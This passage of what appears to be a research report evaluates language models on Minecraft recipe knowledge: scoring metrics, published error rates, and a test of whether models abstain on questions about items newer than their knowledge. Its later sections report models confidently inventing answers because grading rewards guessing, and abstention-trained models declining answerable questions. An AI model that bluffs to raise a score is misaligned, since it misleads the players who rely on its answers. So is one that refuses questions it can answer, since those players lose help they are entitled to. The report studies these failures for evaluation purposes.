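| Ingots made at the crafting table | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| No fuel | Missed | Missed | Caught if the simulator tracks fuel |
| 6 cobblestone mined for a furnace that takes 8 | Missed | Missed | Caught |

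People make this last kind of mistake too. Lee and colleagues gave their agent three handwritten plans as starting knowledge. The plan for a diamond lists three iron ore and three ingots among its requirements, but its steps call for mining and smelting only two before making an iron pickaxe, which takes three ingots.

The same plan lists six sticks as a requirement, but its steps call for five. The mismatch is harmless because sticks are crafted four at a time, so a player who wants five ends up with eight. The plan also doesn't mention fuel, but it produces 21 planks and crafting uses only 11. The remaining ten would burn long enough to smelt 15 items.

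### Scoring an answer

Comparing models requires scores as well as a list of mistakes. Let V be the set of items under test and C the set of those that have a recipe. For an item v, Q(v) is the set of ingredients with their quantities, and R(v) is the full set of requirements, which also includes any tool, workstation and fuel. A hat marks the version of a set given in the model's answer, N keeps only the names in a set, and **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

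Two scores cover the recipe alone. The first counts a recipe as right if it names the correct ingredients, and exact match also requires the correct quantities:

$$\text{Correct ingredients} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{v \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[N(\hat{Q}(v)) = N(Q(v))\big]$$

$$\text{Exact match} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{v \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{Q}(v) = Q(v)\big]$$

The next pair gives the share of items for which the answer leaves out something necessary, and the share for which it adds something unnecessary:

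$$\text{Missing} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \mathbf{1}\big[N(R(v)) \setminus N(\hat{R}(v)) \neq \emptyset\big]$$

$$\text{Extra} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \mathbf{1}\big[N(\hat{R}(v)) \setminus N(R(v)) \neq \emptyset\big]$$

An item can count towards both. If an answer replaces the stone pickaxe with a wooden one, the stone pickaxe is missing and the wooden one is extra, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%.

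Lee and colleagues use a stricter score, the share of items whose whole requirement set is right:

$$\text{Whole set} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{R}(v) = R(v)\big]$$

They compute it over 67 goal items and call it experienced graph accuracy, because their agent builds its graph from experience.

Structural Hamming distance compares two dependency graphs as a whole. It is the number of links that someone would have to add, remove or reverse to turn one graph into the other. If E is the set of correct links and Ê the set in the answer, then

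$$\text{SHD} = |E \setminus \hat{E}| + |\hat{E} \setminus E| - \text{(number of reversed links)}$$

The subtraction keeps a reversed link from counting twice, once as missing and once as extra. Some programs count it twice, so a published distance is hard to interpret without the formula. Yu and Lu report distances but do not give the formula they used.

Making an iron pickaxe involves 11 items, from logs to the pickaxe itself, and eight of them have recipes. The correct graph, with one extra node for fuel, has 19 links. The faulty plan gets the following scores.

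| Score | Result | Items or links responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredients | 7 of 8 (88%) | Stone pickaxe, which the plan never makes |
| Exact match | 6 of 8 (75%) | Stone pickaxe, furnace |
| Missing prerequisites | 3 of 11 (27%) | Stone pickaxe, raw iron, iron ingot |
| Extra prerequisites | 2 of 11 (18%) | Raw iron, iron ingot |
| Whole set right | 7 of 11 (64%) | Stone pickaxe, furnace, raw iron, iron ingot |
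| Structural Hamming distance | 8 | 6 missing links, 2 extra |

The plan is mostly right by the first two scores, but it does not produce a pickaxe. The ingots count as an exact match because one raw iron is the correct ingredient, even though the plan uses the wrong workstation. The furnace adds nothing to the distance because the distance ignores quantities. Leaving out the stone pickaxe accounts for half of the distance because it removes three links into that item and one out of it from the graph.

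The checker also has to fix the list of items in advance, or a plan could score better because it omits an item. If the list included only items that the plan mentions, the stone pickaxe and its four links would drop out of the graph, correct ingredients would rise to 100%, and the distance would fall to four.

Even the strictest of these scores treats each item separately. The iron pickaxe counts as right because its own requirements are right, but a player who follows the plan never gets the ingots for it. That player can obtain only six of the 11 items. The formula for whole sets also leaves out how many items a recipe yields, so an answer with only two planks per log could still get a perfect score.

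A distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. In Yu and Lu's test, an empty graph is at a distance of 32 from the correct graph, so the correct graph has 32 links. They describe a rival method with an average distance of 10 as having over 30% errors or omissions, which is about 10 divided by 32. This comparison is useful, but it isn't a true percentage, because a graph with many extra links can have a distance above 32.

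Nottingham and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both report two averages for quantity errors, one that keeps each error's sign and one that ignores it. The furnace recipe in the faulty plan is off by −2. If another recipe were off by +2, the signed average would be zero and the unsigned average would be two. The sign matters because collecting too little stops the player, while collecting too much only wastes time. Nottingham and colleagues found that their agent coped well with wrong quantities and often ended up with a surplus.

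### Looking up the rules or running the plan

Looking up claims in the game's data is fast and gives a reason for each error. It works for every item, including ones that take hours to obtain, and the results don't depend on chance. But it checks steps separately, so it misses plans whose steps are each correct but don't work together.

A text simulator applies the rules to an inventory without drawing a world. Lee and colleagues used MC-TextWorld, in which mining succeeds immediately if the agent has the right tool and mining is the correct way to get the item. Like the inventory run described above, it doesn't test whether the agent can find the iron or survive the trip. *BIPACE* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a similar simulator, TextCraft, and grouped its goals by the depth of their crafting chains.

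Running the plan in the full game tests much more, including things that nobody thought to write into a simulator, but the plan can then fail for reasons unrelated to the instruction. In Nottingham and colleagues' tests, agents had up to 1,000 steps to collect logs or sand. Neither item has a prerequisite, but the agents succeeded less often with sand because it is rarer. A poor controller can also make a correct plan fail. One success in an unmodified game shows that a plan can work, but after a failure, testers may need to repeat the run several times and look at what went wrong.

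Researchers often simplify the game, which limits what they can prove with a run. In MineRL, one of Lee and colleagues' environments, crafting and smelting succeed automatically if the agent has the required items and picks the right action, so a run does not test instructions about where to place items on the grid. The software also places additional ore near the agent, with iron only at heights from 26 to 43, so a run cannot be used to check advice about where to look for iron. Their other environment, Mineflayer, needed no additional ore because its controller was better at gathering.

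A successful run also does not show that every step was necessary. A plan that has the player make a stone sword before mining iron will still produce the pickaxe. To find unnecessary prerequisites, Yu and Lu's agent first confirms that a set of items is enough to get the result, then repeats the action without each item in turn. In their example, the initial hypothesis is that making planks takes a log and a crafting table. The agent gets no planks without the log but still gets them without the table, so it keeps the log in the graph and removes the link from the table.

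One success without an item shows that the player doesn't need it. A failure could be bad luck, so the agent keeps an item as a prerequisite only if every attempt without it fails, up to a set number of attempts. The method can go wrong when one item can replace another. If the starting set for smelting contains both coal and planks, the agent can remove either and burn the other, so it would conclude that smelting needs neither.

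When checking a model's answers, it makes sense to look up each claim in the game data first, then run the whole plan through a simulator that tracks the inventory. Testing in the full game is worth the effort when the data doesn't cover a claim or when the data and the simulator disagree.

### Correct steps that a checker may reject

A checker can also be wrong, usually because its answer key leaves out valid answers. Nottingham and colleagues give the example of coal, which a player can mine or replace with charcoal by burning wood in a furnace. Their agent keeps whichever route it discovers first, which is enough for an agent, but an answer key needs to include both.

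An instruction can rely on a true claim and still be impossible for a particular player to follow. *Blast Furnace*, also in the wiki copy, describes a block that smelts ores and raw metals twice as fast as a furnace. "Smelt the raw iron in a blast furnace" therefore names a method that works. But the recipe for a blast furnace includes iron ingots, so a player who starts with nothing can't use one to make their first ingots unless they find one, for example in a village. The checker should accept the claim about smelting but reject a plan that has this player use a blast furnace without first finding one.

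A program that compares names literally can mark correct instructions as wrong when materials are interchangeable. For example, a recipe may list the tag #minecraft:planks, which accepts any item in that group, according to *Recipe Creator*. A program that does not expand the tag would reject "oak planks". The rules for mixing materials can also differ between editions. According to Gamepur, a player can make a furnace from a mix of cobblestone, blackstone and cobbled deepslate in Java Edition, but has to use eight of the same block in Bedrock.

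Leftover items are easier to overlook. If someone corrected the faulty plan but still didn't mention fuel, a strict checker would wrongly report that smelting is impossible. The spare plank, the spare sticks and the old wooden pickaxe are just enough fuel for the three ingots. The instruction is still incomplete, since a beginner may not know that a furnace needs fuel. The checker should record "does not mention fuel" and "has no fuel" as different errors.

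Vague wording is harder to check because the checker has to decide what the text means before testing it. "Get some wood, make a pickaxe and mine iron" gives no quantities and does not name the kind of pickaxe. One solution is to run the plan twice, first literally, using only what the text states, and then generously, filling each gap with any choice the rules allow at that point. The plan is correct if the literal run succeeds, incomplete if only the generous run succeeds, and wrong if both fail. Some evaluators instead give vague instructions to a model judge, which adds the judge's errors to the score.

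How leniently to judge a missing step depends on who will follow the instruction. An experienced player who reads "smelt the iron" will add fuel to the furnace without thinking about it, but a program that carries out the plan word for word will not, so the furnace won't light.

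## Measuring how often models get recipes and prerequisites wrong

Published error rates for game recipes come from a few tests that use different models, item lists, question wordings and criteria for a right answer. Two models' scores can therefore be far apart even if the models would score about the same on a single test. The models tested are also old or small by the standards of late 2026.

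### Recipe scores for Codex and a small open model

In their 2023 test, Nottingham and colleagues scored Codex's entries for all 391 Minecraft items and, separately, for the 37 items in the game's basic tool chain. The chain consists of 25 tools (a hoe, shovel, axe, pickaxe and sword in each of five materials) and 12 items players need along the way, such as sticks, cobblestone, iron ingots and a furnace.

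Lee and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. To get a first draft of a dependency graph for their agent, they asked the model what each of 67 items requires. When an answer mentioned an item not on the list, their software added it and queried the model about it too, which brought the total to 75. The scores below are for this draft, before the agent made any corrections.

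| Measure | Codex, 391 items | Codex, 37 tool items | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 75 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredients | 66% | 81% | 23% |
| Exact match | 55% | 69% | 8% |
| Something unnecessary added | 42% | 8% | 57% |
| Something necessary left out | 35% | 26% | 57% |
| Right about needing a crafting table or furnace | 84% | 96% | not reported |
| Right about whether the player collects or crafts the item | 57% | 100% | not reported |

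The last column is not directly comparable with the other two because Lee and colleagues scored the whole list of required items, while the first two Codex scores cover only the recipe. The item lists and prompts also differ. The table therefore doesn't show that Codex knew three times as many recipes as Qwen, although Lee and colleagues say that small models have limited knowledge of Minecraft.

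The bottom row of the table shows that Codex was often wrong about whether an item has a recipe. For example, it listed glass as something players can collect without tools or crafting, when they have to smelt sand. If a model gives a craftable item no recipe, or invents a recipe for something players can only collect, it cannot get the ingredients right. The score for ingredients therefore could not exceed 57% if it covered all 391 items. Since it is 66%, it probably covers only the items that have recipes, which would mean Codex's overall record was worse than that figure suggests.

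For tool items, Codex left out something necessary about three times as often as it added something unnecessary. Omissions are usually more serious because they stop the player. Across the full list, additions were more common, perhaps partly because Codex invented recipes for items that players can only collect, which would count as additions.

Qwen often listed an item that wasn't needed and left out one that was. Its list of items was wrong in 77% of cases. In 57% of cases the list had an added item and in 57% it had a missing one, so about 37% must have had both errors. The iron pickaxe recipe is an example, because it listed raw iron in place of the right item.

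Six of the 75 items (about 8%) do not exist in Minecraft. The 67 items that Lee and colleagues started with are all real, so the six must be among the eight that Qwen introduced without being asked about them. Yet 23% of the items depended on at least one of these six, directly or through other items.

### A quiz of 754 recipe questions

Yu and Lu turned the crafting recipes of Minecraft 1.19 into 754 questions, such as which materials a diamond sword needs. Each prompt included three worked examples, and the model had to list item names in a fixed format but in any order. The answer key accounted for every recipe when an item has more than one. Yu and Lu did not test quantities, so a model that would wrongly use nine cobblestones for a furnace would still get the furnace question right.

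OpenAI's GPT models did much better than the open models. Yu and Lu show the accuracies in a chart and give only the ranking in the text. They also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Doing this with the recipe questions raised the open models' scores, but Yu and Lu do not describe a separate set of test questions, so the models may have memorised the answers.

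A memorised recipe works for a player on version 1.19, but it can mislead when the rules change. In another of Yu and Lu's experiments, a model read records of what an agent was carrying before and after an action and worked out which items the action needed. The agent then tested the guess. Under the ordinary rules, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, led to the right result in 23 of 35 attempts, and in 27 after fine-tuning. When the researchers altered the recipes, it succeeded in 16 attempts without fine-tuning and 15 with it. The differences are small, but they suggest that fine-tuning taught the model one set of recipes without making it better at working out new ones. A fine-tuned 13-billion-weight version succeeded in only five attempts under the ordinary rules and in none under the altered ones.

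### What newer tests measure

Nobody appears to have published a recipe test like these for the strongest models available in 2026. The rates above describe older or smaller models, so they don't show how often today's models are wrong. Current models probably know common Minecraft recipes much better than Codex did, but the size of the improvement is unknown. The nearest recent figures are for general questions about the game. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 24.3% without retrieval and 68.5% with it. The best score without retrieval was 54.1%, for Gemini 3 Flash.

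Several other tests involve crafting but do not measure how well a model recalls recipes. The TextCraft prompt in *BIPACE* lists the available recipes and includes an instruction not to invent new ones. A high score shows that a model can combine the listed recipes in the right order, which doesn't require recalling any.

Factorio, a game about building automated factories, also has exact recipes. In *Factorio Learning Environment* (2025), models get a manual and play by writing Python programs that use 27 basic commands. A factory can fail because of a bug in the program or a bad layout, so the results don't measure knowledge of recipes alone.

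In *Orak* (2025), models had to craft eight Minecraft items, with three attempts at each and at most 100 steps per attempt. o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each made six of them, including a bucket, a golden sword and a diamond pickaxe. An agent has to work through all the earlier tools to make a diamond pickaxe, so this is fairly good evidence that these models could handle the main tool chain. All three failed to make an enchanting table and a nether portal, but these failures are harder to interpret because the models could have known what was needed and run out of steps. The portal also has no crafting recipe, because players build an obsidian frame and light it.

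In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. To measure how well agents explore, they removed tasks that depend mainly on knowledge of Minecraft's own rules, leaving 1,497 of the original 3,382. Their results help show how agents handle prerequisites, but the test avoids unusual recipes by design.

Repeating the Codex test on a current model would take little effort, since the game's files contain every recipe. The tester should ask for the tool, workstation and fuel as well as the ingredients, and report missing prerequisites separately from wrong quantities. Running the original item list alongside a newer one would also help separate progress in the models from changes in the game.

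### From item errors to failed plans

A plan can fail because of a single wrong item, so even a moderate error rate per item can ruin most plans. Suppose that a model gets each item right with probability p, and that its errors are independent, meaning that an error on one item makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all n items in a plan are right is then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ right}) = p^n$$

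Codex had an exact match on 69% of tool items. The formula gives a probability of 0.69<sup>5</sup>, or about 16%, that all five such items match exactly. An iron pickaxe requires eight recipes, which lowers the probability to about 5%.

| Accuracy per item | 3 items all right | 5 items all right | 8 items all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 69% | 33% | 16% | 5% |
| 81% | 53% | 35% | 19% |
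| 95% | 86% | 77% | 66% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

To have a 90% chance of getting all eight recipes right, a model would need to get each one right about 98.7% of the time. By this formula, a model with 95% accuracy per recipe would make at least one error in about a third of its iron pickaxe plans.

The formula is only a rough guide, because a model's errors are not independent. Many recipes follow a shared pattern, so a model that gets the recipe for a stone pickaxe right will probably get the one for an iron pickaxe right too. Errors therefore cluster in certain plans. Suppose half of all plans use only familiar items, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and the other half use only obscure ones, which it gets right 43% of the time. The average per item is still 69%, but the model would get all five items right in 77% of the familiar plans and 1% of the obscure ones. That is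 39% overall, compared with the 16% the formula gives. The overall figure could be as high as 69%, if each plan's items were either all right or all wrong, or as low as zero, if every plan had at least one error.

Because items depend on each other, some errors matter far more than others. A mistake in the recipe for a golden hoe would affect only the golden hoe, but in Codex's answers, logs and wooden axes each require the other. All 37 tool items depend on wood, so a player who followed those entries literally could not get any of them, even though 69% of the recipes were exactly right.

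Lee and colleagues found that an agent could reach 16 of their 67 goals with its starting knowledge. The other 51 required the agent to correct its graph first. Even the 16 partly reflect human help, because the agent also started with the three handwritten plans, which include many of the basic tools. Without those plans, the count would probably have been lower, since only 8% of the model's own answers were an exact match.

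To predict whether plans succeed, the formula should use the probability that each step works in the game, including its tools and workstations. Exact match also only approximates this probability, because a recipe that lists too much material still works and a perfect recipe can fail without the right tool.

In actual play, models can do worse on long tasks than the formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the test by Ju and colleagues, completed 77.7% of single-part tasks. At the same success rate for each part, it would complete about 60% of two-part tasks, 47% of three-part tasks and 36% of four-part tasks, but it completed 23.9% of these longer tasks overall. The instructions for the longer tasks leave out some necessary steps, such as preparing a tool before mining, and the formula doesn't account for the difficulty of recognising that these steps are needed.

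### What raises and lowers the rate

**Rare items.** Models generally know popular facts better than obscure ones. *REAP* (2026), a paper on extracting facts from models without retrieval, reports this pattern from earlier research and finds it again in its own errors on rare subjects. Codex's higher scores on tools fit the pattern, since tools are more common items, as Nottingham and colleagues point out. But tool recipes are also more regular than most. A pickaxe always takes three units of a material and two sticks, so a model that knows one of the five pickaxe recipes can work out the other four.

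The Codex prompt contained two examples, a diamond pickaxe and a diamond, and gave the full recipe for the pickaxe. A model can get the recipe for an iron pickaxe, including the quantities, by replacing the diamonds with iron ingots. Both examples are also on the list of 37 tool items. Some of the 15-point gap between the tools and the full list may therefore come from the prompt.

The same problem affects Yu and Lu's quiz. One of their worked examples shows that a birch chest boat takes a birch boat and a chest, and the question below it asks about an acacia chest boat. A model could answer this correctly without having read about chest boats. Version 1.19 has a chest boat for each of seven woods, so a model can earn several points with one simple rule. A tester who wants to measure memory should choose examples outside the test's recipe families, and could also report a score that counts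 each family once.

**Quantities.** Asking for quantities lowers every score, some much more than others. When Codex named the right ingredients, it got a quantity wrong about one time in six, compared with about two times in three for Qwen. Nottingham and colleagues call quantities the most common error in Codex's answers, but 34% of its recipes had wrong ingredients, and only another 11% had the right ingredients in the wrong quantities. They may have been counting quantity errors in recipes that also had a wrong ingredient.

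On average, Codex's quantities were 1.07 units too low across all items and 0.50 too high for tools, while Qwen's were 0.55 too low. The reported figures do not show how far off Codex's quantities typically were. Nottingham and colleagues give an average absolute error of 2.77, but an average error of −1.07 with their standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.98 would allow at most about 1.45. The figures must therefore come from different sets of errors or different ways of counting them.

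Nottingham and colleagues had the model answer with a Python dictionary because they found that structured code works well for getting knowledge out of a model. A dictionary is also easier to score, but only if the scorer accepts variations in item names. Planks are an ingredient in so many recipes that rejecting "plank" would have marked many good answers wrong. A fixed format can also penalise a model for giving the right recipe in a different form.

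Accuracy also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Yu and Lu tried several values and found that Llama 2 answered recipe questions most accurately at 0.3. None of these tests compared the same model's answers for the same recipes in code and in prose, so it is unclear how well the scores predict the quality of the instructions that players read.

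Common sense is not enough to work out some Minecraft recipes. A player who has never seen the game might guess that a wooden shovel takes wood, but knowing about real compasses would not reveal that a compass takes four iron ingots and one unit of redstone, a mineral that exists only in the game. For this reason, Ju and colleagues used a model to judge which tasks depended on rules that ordinary experience would not suggest, and removed those tasks.

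The effect can be large, at least in a small model. In Lee and colleagues' test, Qwen's first answers were wrong for all six redstone items (the compass, piston, dropper, note block, activator rail and redstone torch). But models can also get a recipe wrong when it matches the real world. Codex got glass wrong, even though people make real glass from sand too.

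## Testing whether a model admits that it does not know

A recipe test gives zero both to a model that invents a recipe for a compass and to one that says it doesn't know. The second reply is better for the player, who can then open the wiki. A player with an invented recipe gathers the wrong materials first and may then suspect that they laid them out badly. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *ConfidenceBench* that a wrong answer can still be useful if the model gives it with low confidence, but can do harm if the model sounds sure. Software can also act on an admission, for example by passing the question to a stronger model or to a person.

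Researchers call a reply an abstention if it states that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. A premise denial instead asserts that something named in the question does not exist, although the model has no way of knowing this.

A model that has never seen an item can't tell whether somebody made it up or the developers added it recently. An item's absence from a list shows that the game doesn't have it only if the list is complete for the version in question. The item list in Minecraft 1.21.6 is complete for that version, so a checker who doesn't find a steel ingot there can say that 1.21.6 has none. A model's memory and a few wiki pages are both incomplete. The player may also have better evidence than the model, such as the item in their inventory.

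### Questions about items that are too new

Thakur and colleagues built their DeclineCraft test around this problem. They split the Minecraft Wiki at 31 March 2025. The models could search only the earlier part, which contains 2,642 pages as they stood on that date. The later part contains 170 pages that editors created between April 2025 and September 2026.

The test has 700 answerable questions based on the earlier pages and 300 unanswerable ones based on the later pages. A language model wrote every question the same way, starting with a short scenario from the earlier pages, such as riding a horse across the plains, and adding a question that required one particular fact. A second model checked that the earlier pages contained the answers to the answerable questions but not to the unanswerable ones. The researchers then read all the unanswerable questions and replaced 21 malformed ones,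 including one about a creeper with a diamond sword.

They left out pages that existed in March 2025 but changed later, so the unanswerable questions concern additions to the game, not changed rules like the new lead recipe. Confidently giving the old slime-ball recipe is a different mistake, which this test doesn't measure.

The prompt instructed the models to say so if they did not know the answer, and gave them a sentence to use. Three models each replied differently when asked how many points of protection copper horse armor gives. The answer is four, but the item's wiki page dates from July 2025, and the earlier pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

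| Kind of reply | Model | Content of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Gemma 4 31B, with wiki passages | The passages list only the other four materials, so it would need to know whether a copper version exists |
| Premise denial | Qwen3 32B, with wiki passages | Copper horse armor is not a recognised item, so it gives 0 points; golden horse armor gives 7 |
| Invented number | Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval | It gives 8 points |

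Only the first reply counts as a correct abstention. Qwen's denial would have been true in March 2025, but the model had no grounds for assuming it was still true when the player asked. It also gave a wrong number. A player whose horse is wearing the armor will probably ignore the denial, but an agent might drop the armor from its plan.

### How often models abstained

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without thinking, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Each of the resulting 40 configurations was tested in three ways: from memory, with five passages from one search of the earlier pages, and with repeated retrieval, in which the model could trigger up to two more rounds of searching if it judged the passages insufficient. The table gives averages over the 40 configurations.

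| Measure | No retrieval | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: gave an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: made an attempt | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Without retrieval, models answered half the questions whose answers they could not have known, and they denied the premise of most of the rest. They attempted nine in ten answerable questions but scored only 24.3% on them, so they should have abstained on many of those too.

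A single retrieval raised the abstention rate significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so retrieval did not just make them more cautious. A passage that lists four kinds of horse armor, none of them copper, may help a model abstain when asked about copper horse armor.

More searching undid part of this gain. Repeated retrieval lowered the abstention rate significantly in 30 configurations and added less than one point of accuracy. One question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the split. Answering from memory, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B invented three types. After one retrieval, it abstained. After further searches, it found the page on an older creature, the Magma Cube, claimed the two were the same, and described the Magma Cube.

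It isn't clear which part of the repeated procedure causes the drop, but longer prompts may be partly responsible. Across 11 models, doubling the number of passages from a single search lowered the average abstention rate from 56.8% to 51.7%, and repeated retrieval lowered it to 44.9%. The scenarios had a similar effect. When the researchers removed them and asked only the question, abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4% across ten models. Models seem more likely to answer when the prompt includes text on a related subject, even if that text doesn't contain the answer.

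### Thinking, size and age

When models had no passages to read, thinking lowered their abstention rate by 14 percentage points on average. The rate fell significantly in eight of the 13 models and rose significantly in none. The drop was largest in Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 45.0% to 6.7%. Slightly more than half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the rest became attempted answers. With one retrieval, thinking hardly changed the average rate, because abstention rose by 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount in the other seven.

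Earlier evidence suggested the opposite. *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of short factual questions on which OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI proposed that reasoning might help a model recognise what it doesn't know. But the reasoning models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. Thakur and colleagues tested that effect better by switching thinking on and off in the same model.

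Larger models gave more accurate answers, but they did not clearly abstain more. Across 20 open models, the rank correlation between size and abstention with one retrieval was −0.24, which is not statistically significant. The correlation between release date and abstention was −0.16 across all 27 models. Size and age may still matter. With 20 models, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.44 or more to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship.

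Individual models differed widely in how often they abstained. With one retrieval, Qwen3-Next abstained on 13.0% of the unanswerable questions. Gemma 4 31B without thinking abstained on 83.3% and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones, so a model can abstain on most unanswerable questions while declining few answerable ones.

### The cost of training models to abstain

A model that always replied "I don't know" would have a perfect abstention rate but would be useless. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking had the highest abstention rate of the 40 configurations, 87.7%, but it attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions. When asked which creature frightens cave spiders, it replied that the passages did not contain the answer, although the answer, armadillos, was in the first passage.

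Some developers train models specifically to abstain. Thakur and colleagues compared three such models with the ordinary models they were made from, using one retrieval.

| Model | Abstention rate, before and after training | Accuracy, before and after training | Answerable questions attempted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% → 89.3% | 49.1% → 22.7% | 43.6% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% → 89.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% | 42.7% |
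| Abstain-R1 3B | 35.7% → 87.7% | 49.1% → 44.9% | 73.1% |

The two Trust-Align models lost more than half their accuracy, mainly because they declined questions they could have attempted. The original model had scored 43.2% on the answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined. When the trained models did answer, they were about as accurate as before.

The comparison puts Trust-Align at a disadvantage because it was trained to abstain whenever the retrieved documents don't state the answer, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory. Abstain-R1 appears to gain 52 points, but it used its own prompt, and the wording of that prompt accounts for 40 of them. With the same prompt, the original model already abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones.

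### How well the findings hold up

A model judge sorted the replies into abstentions, denials and answers. Three students checked it by labelling 70 replies to unanswerable questions, and the judge matched the majority label on 96% of them. It agreed with the individual students more than they agreed with one another. The hardest cases were nine replies that began with the suggested "I don't know" sentence and then denied that the item existed. At least two students labelled seven of the nine as denials, so it is reasonable for the judge to count such replies as denials.

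Some findings depend on counting denials as failures. The researchers also calculated the results under a lenient rule that counts denials as correct abstentions.

| Finding | Denials count as failures | Denials count as abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate with no, one and repeated retrieval | 17.1%, 56.4%, 46.4% | 49.5%, 70.2%, 63.9% |
| One retrieval raises the rate | In 38 of 40 configurations | In 32 of 40 |
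| Repeated retrieval lowers it again | In 30 of 40 | In 22 of 40 |
| Average effect of thinking without retrieval | −14 points | +1.9 points |
| Correlation with release date | −0.16, not significant | +0.47, significant |

The retrieval results hold under both rules, but the result for thinking does not. Thinking mostly changed how models declined, so this test does not show that thinking makes a model more likely to guess in general. Similarly, newer models decline more often than older ones, but by denying that the item exists. The lenient rule is too generous for an assistant, since it would accept Qwen's claim that copper horse armor gives 0 points.

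The prompt may also have made denials more likely, because it did not mention that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. Adding a sentence to say so might turn many denials into abstentions. Thakur and colleagues have not tested this, though it would take little effort.

The test also contains no invented items, because the researchers removed questions about things like steel. A model that never denied that an item exists would lose no points, even if it read the game's complete item list and still said it could not confirm that steel ingots exist. A fuller test would include invented items and give the model the complete list, so that the correct answer is sometimes that the item does not exist.

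Costs and hardware limited the choice of models. The 27 tested include no Claude model, no full-size GPT-5 and no Gemini Pro, so the averages may not apply to the strongest assistants. Several developers do not publish when their models' training text ends, and some of those models might have read the later wiki pages. To check, the researchers scored the models' answers to the unanswerable questions without retrieval. The highest score, 19.8%, came from GPT-OSS 120B, whose training text ends in June 2024, before any of the later pages existed. There was therefore no sign that any model had learned the new pages.

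### Why grading rewards guessing

GPT-OSS earned its 19.8% by guessing. Older rules often carry over to new items, so a model can guess, for example, that a copper tool accepts the same enchantment as an iron one. If GPT-OSS had abstained on every question, it would have scored zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models similarly reward guessing over abstaining. They compare the models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing, and say that developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that bluff.

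Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and an error costs L points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$E[\text{answer}] = p - L(1-p), \qquad E[\text{abstain}] = 0$$

Answering is better when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Under plain marking, a wrong answer loses no points, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of three points raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of nine raises it to 90%.

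Suppose two models take a quiz of 100 recipes. Both know 60 of them and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model abstains on those 40, while the other guesses and can expect to get 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Expected result | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 60 | 70 |
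| Score if errors cost 1 point | 60 | 40 |
| Score if errors cost 3 points | 60 | −20 |

The two models know the same recipes, but plain marking ranks the guesser higher, even though it would give players 30 wrong recipes.

Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, got 26% wrong and got 22% right. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 75% wrong and got 24% right, so it was slightly more accurate despite making almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51.

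Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was partial. They propose including the penalty for wrong answers in the text of each question, so that a model can adjust to it. A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tries this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

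The models abstained more often when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was higher, but they still answered too often because they overestimated their chances of being right. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four had negative scores and would have done better by declining every question.

The same experiment tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. When the questions did not mention a penalty, this method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score with a one-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method even though it makes the model more reliable.

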